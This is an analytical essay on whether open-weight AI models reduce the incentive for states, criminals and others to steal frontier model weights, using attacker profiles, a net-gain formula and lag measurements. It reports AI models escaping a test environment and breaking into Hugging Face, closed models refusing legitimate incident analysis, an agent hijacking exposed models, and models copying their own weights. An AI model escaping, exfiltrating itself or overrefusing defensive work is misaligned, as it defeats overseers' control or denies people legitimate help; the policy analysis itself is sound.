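# How open-weight AI models change the incentive to steal frontier model weights

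## Stolen weights, open weights and four kinds of attacker

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. The companies with the best models keep their weights private, and security researchers have worried for several years that a rival state or a criminal gang will steal them. Meanwhile, other developers publish the weights of models that are nearly as good, and anyone may download them. Each good free model reduces the value of stealing a private one, because a thief gains only what it could not have got more easily some other way. The size of that reduction varies greatly from one kind of thief to another.

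### Why one file is enough

A 2024 study by the American research institute RAND on how to protect weights described them as the learnable parameters "that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The money goes on computing power, data and a great deal of trial and error, but the resulting weights are stored in a file that can be copied like any other. The RAND researchers wrote that in some but not all cases, whoever acquires the weights could use the full model "at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it" (quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, 2024).

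To run a model, the holder loads the weights into the memory of suitable chips and starts a program that does the arithmetic. The program converts the user's text into numbers, uses the weights to transform them layer by layer, and produces the answer one small piece at a time. This requires hardware, but not the training data or the people who built the model. The weights of Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up 1.5 terabytes. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, that puts the model mainly within reach of organisations with serious computing infrastructure, although some developers have run it on clusters of consumer graphics cards. A stolen model of that size would need much the same hardware.

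Weights are also easier to exploit than trade secrets such as training methods, according to Mahmood (2026) in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to a US House committee on behalf of the America First Policy Institute. Trade secrets often need much further work before they are useful, while a thief can use weights at once or fine-tune them, which means training them a little further on new examples. But stolen weights are only one version of a model, a limitation Mahmood did not dwell on. Having them does not give the thief the knowledge to build the next model, and the company they came from will release a better one within months.

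### Who can monitor, refuse or withdraw a model

Most people use the leading models through hosted access. The model runs on the provider's servers, and the user sends requests through an app or a programming interface. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot touch at all to models published with their training data and code and no restrictions on use. They group the four most restrictive levels as "closed". The break comes at the fifth, where the weights become available for download. (Such models are often called open source, usually wrongly. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not the training code.)

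A developer that keeps its weights closed retains a good deal of control after release. Zhang (2026) noted in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that it can still update the safety filters, watch for suspicious patterns of use, cut off a customer, or shut the system down. It loses all of these options once the weights are public. A hosting site can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues thought was a real obstacle to casual misusers, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere.

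For most purposes, a stolen closed model is like an open-weight model, except that only one party has it. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. The provider's filters run outside the model, so they don't come with the weights. Bengio and colleagues therefore warned that stolen weights, held by someone with no reputation or customers to lose, might have none of the original service's protections.

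An incident in July 2026 showed how holding a model's weights can help a defender. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open-weight models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that the company first asked closed Claude models to help investigate. They refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an exploit like launching one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes that running the model on the company's own machines also kept attacker data and credentials in-house. An attacker would also want a model that does not refuse and that no provider monitors, and GLM-5.2 is available for free.

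### The puzzle

GLM-5.2 also illustrates why stealing a model's weights might not be worth the expense and risk. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of July 2026 found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. A thief who copied Opus 4.6 in the week of its release would have had a lead of about four months on those tasks before everyone could download a comparable model for free.

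Some attackers may still have reason to steal frontier weights. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but elsewhere in the same comparison it kept pace only with Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing, so a thief choosing a target in June would probably not have chosen Opus 4.6. New open-weight models keep arriving, but they trail the frontier. Whether a few months' lead on a better model justifies a major intelligence operation depends on the attacker and what they would do with the time.

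### Four kinds of attacker

Bengio and colleagues described closed weights as a target for everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states. That range is too wide to analyse as a single group. Zhang proposed describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the relevant field (biology, say), organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang meant the scheme for developers deciding whether to publish a model, but it also applies fairly well to theft, because the same attributes largely determine whether an attacker can get the file, run it, and use it to do something they could not do before. Attackers can be sorted into four kinds by their aims and means.

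*States with strong AI labs*, mainly China, want to catch up with or overtake a rival's industry and armed forces. They have everything on Zhang's list, including patience, and they already have good models. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so some of the models a Chinese intelligence service could use without stealing were made in China.

*States without frontier labs* may want to steal a leading model for espionage, military planning or cyber operations because they have no prospect of building one. Some have excellent intelligence services, while others would struggle to find enough chips to run a stolen model.

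*Profit-seeking criminals* might use a stolen model for fraud or for breaking into networks, or they might sell the file or demand a ransom without ever running it. They tend to want returns soon, and they will use a cheaper tool if it works well enough.

*Terrorists and lone attackers* want to do harm or make a point, and they seek a model for expertise they lack. They are usually the least able to break into a well-defended company or run a very large model. The exception is a disgruntled employee who already has access.

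These attackers need to be considered separately because those most able to steal a model are not necessarily those who most need it. A foreign intelligence service can attempt thefts that a fraud gang cannot, and defences that keep out criminals may hardly slow it. But the service may need the weights less if its country has its own AI industry. A free model that writes convincing scam emails may meet all the gang's needs without reducing the service's interest in frontier models. The value of a theft, roughly what the stolen model adds to what the attacker could do without it, therefore differs from one attacker to another.

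### What thieves have actually taken

Bengio and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. No confirmed case appears to have come out since, up to early December 2026. News coverage can give the opposite impression because it uses "stolen" and "leaked" for several quite different events.

The clearest thefts have been of trade secrets and code, and neither of two recent US cases is known to involve weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The US Justice Department reported that he had taken more than two thousand pages of confidential material. At the time of the 2025 indictment, the department said the technology concerned the hardware infrastructure behind Google's AI. The indictment alleged that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese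 government. A month after the verdict, the department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced charges against three more engineers and alleged that confidential data had gone to Iran, among other places.

Criminals have also broken into an AI developer. In May 2026 a group named TeamPCP put about 450 code repositories from the French company Mistral up for sale. It asked for about $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, and threatened to publish everything if no buyer appeared. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) records that Mistral confirmed a breach but said core systems and user data were unaffected. The files totalled roughly 5 gigabytes, and Kimi K3's weights are 300 times that size, so TeamPCP did not have a leading model. Even so, the offer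 is the nearest thing on record to a test of the criminal market for stolen weights, and the asking price was low.

Companies can leak their own material by accident. Anthropic published about 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The leak exposed the software around the model, but not the weights. Anlatan, a smaller company that runs the writing and image service NovelAI, complained to the code-hosting site GitHub that a user was "distributing our model and development code". Proprietary models can therefore leak, but NovelAI's was nowhere near the frontier, and the takedown request does not establish how it got out.

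Other attackers misuse access, using a model without ever obtaining its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. Members of a private Discord chat were reportedly using it on the day of the announcement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relayed Bloomberg's account that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was located. "Leaked" is the wrong word, since nobody reported a copied file and Anthropic could in principle cut off the group's access. Criminals misuse access on a larger scale. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, described an AI agent that takes over other people's exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

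The largest campaigns on record involve distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The policy researcher Toner (2026) told the US Senate that AI companies routinely distil their own big models into cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms. In September 2026 the NSA, with the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that the alleged systems spread millions of requests across accounts and platforms. The OECD entry on Anthropic lists this sort of copying under "model theft", although the copier doesn't get the original model, only one with some of its abilities.

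### How much the silence tells us

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nobody finds it missing. Mahmood warned that hackers could take weights from an American lab without detection for long periods, and even a victim who finds out may prefer to keep quiet. Ding's case gives some idea of the delays. The engineer began copying files around May 2022, uploading them to a personal Google account, and was first indicted in March 2024, nearly two years later.

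The absence of any publicly known theft of a frontier model is decent evidence that criminals and lone attackers have not stolen one, but weak evidence about states, whose thefts are probably less likely to become public. A criminal who wants to sell or ransom a model has to tell somebody, and an activist would probably publish it. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten thefts by these attackers become public, but only one in ten thefts by states. Then the absence of reports lowers the odds that a criminal or activist theft took place by nine tenths, but lowers the odds of a state theft by only a tenth.

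Mahmood, citing a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Congress that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal frontier weights, but named no case. A Chinese espionage group has sent tailored deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, though it is unclear whether it was after weights. Some of Mahmood's own evidence weighs against the claim that such theft is regular. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to Chinese developers. A company that held Claude's weights could have generated those answers on its own machines, with no accounts for Anthropic to close. A company short of chips might still prefer to use Anthropic's, but more likely these companies did not have the weights. An intelligence service could still have them without outsiders knowing, if it shared them with nobody.

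## Working out what a theft would add for a given attacker

The marginal value of a theft is what the stolen weights add to the thief's best alternative, which is usually the most useful model it can get without stealing. This parallels the term "marginal risk" in the debate over publishing model weights, which means the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model that only reproduces abilities that are easy to get elsewhere adds very little risk, yet most evaluations still don't measure models against that baseline.

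The incentive to steal model weights can fall while the overall risk of misuse rises. Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in risk from successive open releases can add up to a large increase. Each release also leaves a thief with less to gain.

For a particular attacker, the estimate takes five steps:

1. Name the task the attacker wants the model for.
2. List the other ways it could get that task done.
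3. Pick the best of them, allowing for price and risk.
4. Estimate how much more the stolen model would be worth, and for how long.
5. Subtract the cost of the theft.

### What the attacker wants the model for

In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee lists seven possible motives and doubts several of them, but warns that the post was written hastily.

One way to use a stolen model is to put it online and charge for access. Banerjee thinks this would lose money, because a state such as Russia has too few chips and customers to match OpenAI's prices, and if the model was still unreleased, its owner could release it and undercut the thief. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, argues instead that a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost and eliminate the owner's advantage entirely. Banerjee's view is more convincing. A thief avoids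 the cost of training but still needs chip time for every answer, and chip time is cheaper for a company running at a large scale.

Another possible motive is to learn how the victim builds its models. Banerjee expects little from this, because weights reveal a model's architecture but not much about how the company trained it. If the company trained the model on its own internal documents, however, a thief might get some of its secrets by asking the model. Banerjee adds that an intruder who can reach the weights has probably already taken many of those secrets.

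The other human motives are easier to accept as stated. An attacker might want to remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons development. It might sell the weights to another state, perhaps for $100 million or more. It might want an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up AI research. Or it might publish the weights because it believes models should be open, though Banerjee thinks a state would keep the theft secret to avoid diplomatic damage.

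The list also includes a model that copies its own weights to computers its developer does not monitor. That is a problem of controlling AI systems, and open-weight models do little to change it.

Even a clear motive may be too broad to use in the estimate. "Cyber operations", for instance, covers both finding software flaws and breaking into a network without human help. A free model might be good enough at finding flaws but fail at breaking in, so an attacker interested in both needs a separate estimate for each.

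### What it could use instead

An attacker could instead use an open-weight model, which is as private as stolen weights. AISI notes that users can also adapt open-weight models to particular tasks and pay only for computing. An attacker who mainly wants privacy therefore gains nothing by stealing, and one who wants both privacy and ability gains only the stolen model's extra ability. A state with its own AI industry can also use its own labs' models, including unpublished ones.

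Hosted access gives the attacker a stronger model than open weights do, for a modest fee. The provider's monitoring and refusals matter a great deal to an attacker planning an intrusion but hardly at all to one translating a public document.

Even users whom the providers ban can often buy access through resellers. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, whose makers do not allow their use in China. The resellers forward each customer's requests through accounts registered abroad. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* reports that customers can usually pay about a tenth of the official price. The provider's safeguards still apply to these requests, which also pass through the reseller. Resold access is therefore a good substitute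 for stolen weights in ordinary programming work, but a poor one in work that involves state secrets.

Distillation takes more effort, but it gives the copier its own model, which no provider can withdraw. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that Chinese companies using distillation have significantly shortened their development times and cut their training costs. It also alleges that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5, a leading closed model, to train Kimi K3. Moonshot then published K3's weights. If the allegation is right, anyone who downloads K3 gets some of the benefit of distillation without doing it themselves.

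Finally, the attacker can hire people. A skilled hacker with a free model may do better than a novice with a stolen one. Most capable attackers will combine several of these options, so the best alternative to theft is the combination that works best for the task, given its price and the chance of exposure. It doesn't have to include the most capable model on the market.

### Putting a number on the gain

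A simple formula for the expected net gain from attempting a theft is

**N = p × v × L − c**

Here *p* is the chance that the theft succeeds, and *v* is how much more the stolen model is worth per year than the best alternative. If a free model is worth $3 billion a year to a government and the stolen one would be worth $5 billion, *v* is $2 billion. *L* is the number of years from when the thief starts using the model until a free model matches it. The cost, *c*, includes the operation, which the attacker pays for even if the theft fails, and the expected cost of retaliation, such as sanctions or arrests.

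Banerjee notes that AI companies would probably tighten their security after a theft, so an attacker might have only "one chance", although Banerjee would not be surprised if it had many. A spy service that can get into a lab today might therefore do better to wait for a more valuable model. *c* should also include the value of any later theft the attacker would give up by stealing now.

The formula includes *L* because one theft yields only a temporary lead. Once a free model is as good for the thief's purpose, *v* falls to zero, even though the stolen model works as well as ever. To stay ahead, the thief would have to steal again, at further cost and probably against better defences.

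Setting *N* to zero gives the break-even lag, *c* / (*p* × *v*). If free models catch up sooner than that, the theft is not worth attempting.

### A state and a gang

The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of any real attacker.

| | State | Criminal gang |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *p* | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Extra value per year, *v* | $2 billion | $5 million |
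| Time until a free equal, *L* | 4 months | 4 months |
| Cost, *c* | $100 million | $1 million |
| Expected value before cost | $200 million | about $17,000 |
| Net gain, N | $100 million | a loss of about $983,000 |
| Break-even lag | 2 months | 20 years |

For the state, each year of lead is worth 0.3 × $2 billion, or $600 million. Four months are therefore worth $200 million, and the theft nets $100 million. If the lag were two months, the net gain would be zero.

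The state's timing matters almost as much as the lag. If it obtains the weights two months after the model's release and needs another month to set them up, it has only one month of lead left and the operation loses $50 million. If it has the model running two months before release, it gets six months of lead and nets $200 million. An unreleased model can therefore be a better target even if it doesn't speed up the state's own research.

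The gang's expected value is only $50,000 for each year of lead, so no realistic lead would make the attempt worthwhile. The main obstacle is its low chance of success. With a four-month lead, the gang would need at least a 60 percent chance of success to make the theft worthwhile, which is hard to imagine without help from inside the company.

The state is close enough to break-even that a change of a few months in the lag could decide whether it attempts the theft. A slightly shorter lag makes no difference to the gang, which would not attempt the theft anyway. Open-weight models matter to the gang mainly because they keep *v* small. Without them, the stolen model might be worth $50 million a year to the gang instead of $5 million, and the break-even lag would drop from 20 years to two.

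The formula also helps assess Banerjee's claim that stolen weights have little resale value if open models are only a couple of months behind. A buyer should pay no more than the extra value the model will bring it. With *v* at $2 billion a year, a working copy with two months of lead left is worth about $330 million, well above Banerjee's $100 million. A short lag alone is therefore not enough to eliminate the resale value. The claim is more plausible if, as Banerjee assumes, the only buyers would be countries racing to build advanced AI. Such countries tend to have decent models already, so their *v* is probably lower.

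A steady value per year is the wrong measure for attackers who want to use a model only once. In an August 2024 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the RAND researcher Sella Nevo accepted that newer models would reduce the value of a stolen one in competition between countries. Nevo was more worried about someone using a model "to do something terrible", which they could still do after a better model came out. That is right about the harm, but an attacker who can wait will have no need to steal if someone later publishes an equally dangerous model. Theft would give them the capability sooner, which may be worth a lot if defenders are using the time to prepare.

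### When nobody knows how long the lead will last

A thief has to decide whether to steal a model before knowing when an equally capable open-weight model will be released. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to handle that uncertainty, though it is about whether a developer should publish a model and treats theft as only one way around a developer's decision not to publish.

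Commey considers a developer whose model is useful for both attack and defence. The developer can keep the model behind hosted access, give selected defenders a copy before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with hardly any. Three groups respond to the choice. Sophisticated adversaries will look for a substitute if the developer withholds the model, and so will defenders, who are scattered software maintainers and organisations. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

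While the developer withholds the model, an adversary or defender finds an adequate substitute after a random time *T*, which Commey assumes is exponentially distributed. Anyone still searching therefore has the same chance of success in the coming week, no matter how long they have already searched. Each group has a single rate, λ (lambda), and waits 1/λ years on average. In Commey's baseline, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 per year and an average wait of 1.05 years, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and an average wait of 1.43 years.

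Most groups have several routes to a substitute, such as developing a model, distilling one, buying access or waiting for a foreign release. If the routes are independent, their rates add up. The chance that a route with rate λ has produced nothing by time *t* is e^(−λt), so the chance that two routes have both produced nothing is e^(−λ₁t) × e^(−λ₂t) = e^(−(λ₁+λ₂)t), the same as for a single route with rate λ₁ + λ₂. An attacker who expects a good open release in four months on average (a rate of 3 per year) and could distil a substitute in a year on average (a rate of 1 per year) has a combined rate of 4 per year and an average wait of three months.

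The rates also depend on how hard a group searches. In Commey's account, a group searches harder, and so finds a substitute sooner, if it values access more or can search more easily. The states that would benefit most from a stolen model therefore also have the most reason to pursue every alternative to theft.

To compare early access with late access, Commey discounts the future at a rate ρ (rho) of 0.35 per year, so that access a year from now counts for about 70 percent as much as access today. Adding up a group's discounted access over all future time gives

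**A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]**

With the baseline numbers, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. Immediate publication would give each group 1/ρ, or 2.86. Withholding the model therefore reduces defenders' access more (by 0.95 years) than that of the adversaries it is meant to stop (by 0.77). This happens whenever adversaries have a higher rate than defenders.

Publishing a model adds *q* × e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability at time *t*, where *q* is how useful the model is to that group and λ is the rate at which the group would otherwise get something as good. If *q* is 1 for everyone, immediate publication adds 0.39 to the adversaries' expected capability after a year and 0.50 to the defenders'. For opportunistic attackers with no other route, λ is close to zero, so publication adds almost all of *q*. Withholding a model therefore delays only groups without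 other routes to something as good, and does not delay a state that already has an adequate substitute.

This doesn't mean developers should publish everything. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions about misuse, defence and the other inputs. Publishing with safeguards gave the best outcome in 43.6 percent of them. Giving defenders a head start was best in 31.3 percent, keeping the model closed in 18.3 percent and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Keeping the model closed was best in 7.7 percent of combinations under a narrower range and 32.3 percent under a wider one.

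Commey does not calculate how long a thief would stay ahead. The following step is an addition to the model and not a result from the paper. Commey's λ includes theft as one of the routes, so a thief must first take it out and count only the rates of the alternatives. If the thief has the model from the first day, its discounted access is 1/ρ. Without the theft, it would have had A. The difference is the expected discounted time for which the theft puts it ahead:

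**1/ρ − λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)] = 1 / (λ + ρ)**

This can replace *L* in the formula for net gain, which becomes N = *p* × *v* / (λ + ρ) − *c*.

If the invented state's only alternative to theft is to wait for an open release, and the wait averages four months, λ is 3. With Commey's discount rate, the lead is worth 1/3.35, or about 0.30 years, and the theft nets about $79 million. If the state also has a distillation programme that would take a year on average, the total rate rises to 4 and the lead falls to about 0.23 years. The net gain then falls by about half, to about $38 million, even though distillation is much slower than waiting for an open release.

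The gang's discount rate alone makes the theft not worthwhile. Even if no free model ever matched the stolen one (λ = 0), the lead would be worth 1/0.35, or 2.9 years, far short of the 20 the gang needs.

The actual lead can also be much shorter or longer than the average. With λ at 3, there is a 22 percent chance that an equally capable free model appears within a month and a 5 percent chance that the lead lasts more than a year. A state that cares most about the small chance of a long lead might steal the weights when a more cautious state would not.

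These calculations follow Commey's model in treating a substitute as either adequate or worthless. In practice, an open model that meets most of the attacker's needs will reduce *v* well before one fully matches the stolen model, so the formula probably overstates the value of a theft unless *v* already allows for that decline.

The model also assumes that the routes are independent, which is doubtful if developers of open-weight models rely on distillation. If American companies stopped distillation, attackers would lose that route and might also wait longer for the next good open release. Adding the rates would then overstate how good the remaining alternatives were.

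Commey chose the rates for illustration rather than measuring them. The paper's list of unknown quantities includes the time sophisticated actors need to find an adequate substitute. Published lags between open and closed models help estimate λ but don't give it directly, because an attacker may lack the hardware to run a model it has downloaded.

### Where estimates go wrong

If a country can download a model that is four months behind the stolen one on the task it cares about, the theft gains it roughly four months. Some estimates instead compare a stolen model with having no AI at all. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), in a passage arguing for hardware that protects weights, warns that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", which might be true of a country limited to its own weak models.

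Nevo's valuation of the weights has a similar problem. Nevo noted that stealing them would save a thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs. But the thief saves that money only if it would otherwise have trained a comparable model, and few attackers would. If an open-weight model would have served the attacker just as well, the training costs overstate what the theft gained.

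The value of a stolen model also depends on the attacker's task, so it isn't proportional to the model's benchmark score. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found an average gap of about 7 points between the best models and the best open-weight ones, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Those 7 points might be worth nothing to a fraudster if both models already write convincing emails. They could be worth a great deal for a task with a capability threshold, a level of ability below which a model nearly always fails. Suppose an intrusion takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. If one model gets each step right 95 percent of the time and another 99 percent, a gap of four points on a test of single steps, the first will complete the intrusion 36 percent of the time and the second 82 percent.

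The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's 7 points correspond to an average of three months, but leading open models were four to seven months behind in AISI's July 2026 cyber tests, according to Commey. The invented state's net gain would be $50 million with a three-month lag and $250 million with a seven-month lag, if its other figures stayed the same. A state that wanted the model for hacking but used the three-month average could underestimate its gain by a factor of five.

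## Measuring how far open models trail closed ones on the attacker's task

Published estimates of the lag for a single model can differ by a factor of four. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 Pro did about as well as closed models released two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), ran different tests and found V4 Pro about eight months behind.

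Other estimates fall in between. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks and more than seven months behind in a simulated attack on a company network.

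| Tests used | Closed model at a similar level | Lag of V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | none (V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | more than 7 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

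In the earlier example, a hypothetical state spent $100 million on a theft and gained $600 million for each year of lead. It would come out $10 million ahead if open models lagged by 2.2 months, and $300 million ahead if they lagged by eight months. Before using a published lag in that calculation, it helps to know what the testers tested and how they decided that one model had caught up with another.

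### Looking back for a match

The usual method is to score the open model and then find the date when a closed model first scored as well. Raschka (2026) does this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an Artificial Analysis index designed to stay comparable over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier, which is the lag at release.

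Raschka's figures for other large releases range from about two to six months, with no obvious trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

The lag is shortest on the day an open model is released, then grows by one day each day until a better open model arrives. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI accounts for this growth by averaging over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the last date on which the closed frontier was no better. The average lag was four months, compared with Epoch's estimate of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

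CAISI's scoring borrows from the statistics of school exams, where a strong student is one who gets hard questions right and a hard question is one that only strong students get right. Each model has an ability θ (theta) and each task a difficulty δ (delta), and the chance that the model completes the task is

**p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))**

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from all the results together, giving equal weight to each of five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It reports ability on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day before V4 Pro, scored 1,260, and V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times V4 Pro's.

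How much this gap matters depends on how hard the task is. If V4 Pro succeeds 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than 99 percent of the time, an improvement few attackers would spend much to get. If V4 Pro succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 percent of the time. If V4 Pro succeeds once in a hundred attempts, GPT-5.5 should succeed about once in eight.

A single ability score also hides large differences between fields. V4 Pro did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent against 60 for Opus 4.6. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, it scored 46 against 63. If CAISI had given mathematics more weight, V4 Pro's lag would have been shorter.

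### Why private tests give longer lags

PortBench is private, as are most of the ARC-AGI-2 questions CAISI used. Open models tend to do worse on questions their developers haven't seen. In a 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, open models trailed closed ones by eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six months on public ones. The lag on each benchmark was the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so, with scores usually set five percentage points apart.

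One explanation is that developers of open models train harder for the public tests, or let some of the questions get into their training data. Epoch AI thinks this may cause its four-month figure to understate the gap. Developers' claims about their own models can also understate it. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as somewhere between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

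A less damning explanation is that some of the outside companies that host open models for private tests run them badly. Testers often use these companies so that the questions don't reach the developer. Bad hosting can't explain CAISI's result for V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the weights on its own rented servers and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. CAISI had also committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 Pro look weak.

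An attacker's task is more like a private test than a public one, because no developer has practised on the particular network the attacker wants to enter. The longer lags found on private tests are therefore probably the better starting point for estimating the value of a theft, although some of these tests may favour closed models whose developers have had access to the questions.

### Eight points, four months

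Epoch AI's measurements for early 2026 look inconsistent at first. On its index, the best open model trailed the best closed one by an average of 8 points. Epoch AI calculates that the best closed models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, but the measured lag was four months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI treats near ties. A model's score is an estimate, so Epoch AI recalculated all the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. An open model could therefore score lower and still count as having caught up, if chance might explain the gap. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

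The remaining month probably reflects how fast closed models were improving at the time. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score rose from 150.0 to 161.7, or about 16.5 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes a little under six months.

The rule for ties can matter even more for a single model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2 on the index, 0.8 points below GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. If that gap counts, V4 Pro had not yet caught up with GPT-5 and was more than eight months behind. But the gap is well within the margin of error. If V4 Pro counts as level with GPT-5 and the almost identical GPT-5 Pro, the first closed model clearly ahead of it is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November, and the lag is about five months. The two estimates differ by three months because the frontier hardly moved between August and November.

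A gap in ability can also grow suddenly while the gap in time barely changes. GPT-5.5 Pro raised the top score by 3.2 points on the day it came out. That is almost three months of progress at 14 points a year, but open models were only a day further behind than the day before.

A thief should care about both gaps, because the gap in ability largely determines *v* (the extra value per year) and the gap in time determines *L* (how long the lead lasts). If closed models improve faster and open ones stay the same number of months behind, *L* stays the same but *v* goes up. Something like this may be happening now. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, a rise of about 27 points a year. At that rate, a four-month lead equals 9 points, compared with fewer than 5 at the long-run rate.

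### How long a new model stays ahead

All of these lags measure the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match, but a thief wants to know how long an open model will take to match the closed model they are about to steal. The two are equal only if open and closed models both keep improving at a steady pace.

Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and no open-weight model outscored it until Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July 2026, about eight months later. K3 also overtook GPT-5.2 Pro, which had been out for seven and a half months, and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had been out for a little under six.

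These figures don't account for error in the scores, and GLM-5.2 had come within about a point of Gemini 3 Pro by mid-June. Even so, a thief who stole any of these three models on its release day and expected the average four-month lead would have underestimated the lead.

Closed models' lead lasts a little longer still for an attacker who doesn't want a provider to see its requests, because it must wait until it can download an open model's weights. Moonshot offered K3 on its own servers 11 days before it published the weights. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished its safety work. Some indexes, including Epoch AI's, date K3 from its first appearance, which leaves out the 11-day wait for the weights.

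Attackers who can't run the largest open models are further behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of August 2025, models that fit on a consumer graphics card were matching frontier performance within a year or less. A criminal limited to one such card might therefore be up to a year behind, while a state with a data centre would be behind by only a few months.

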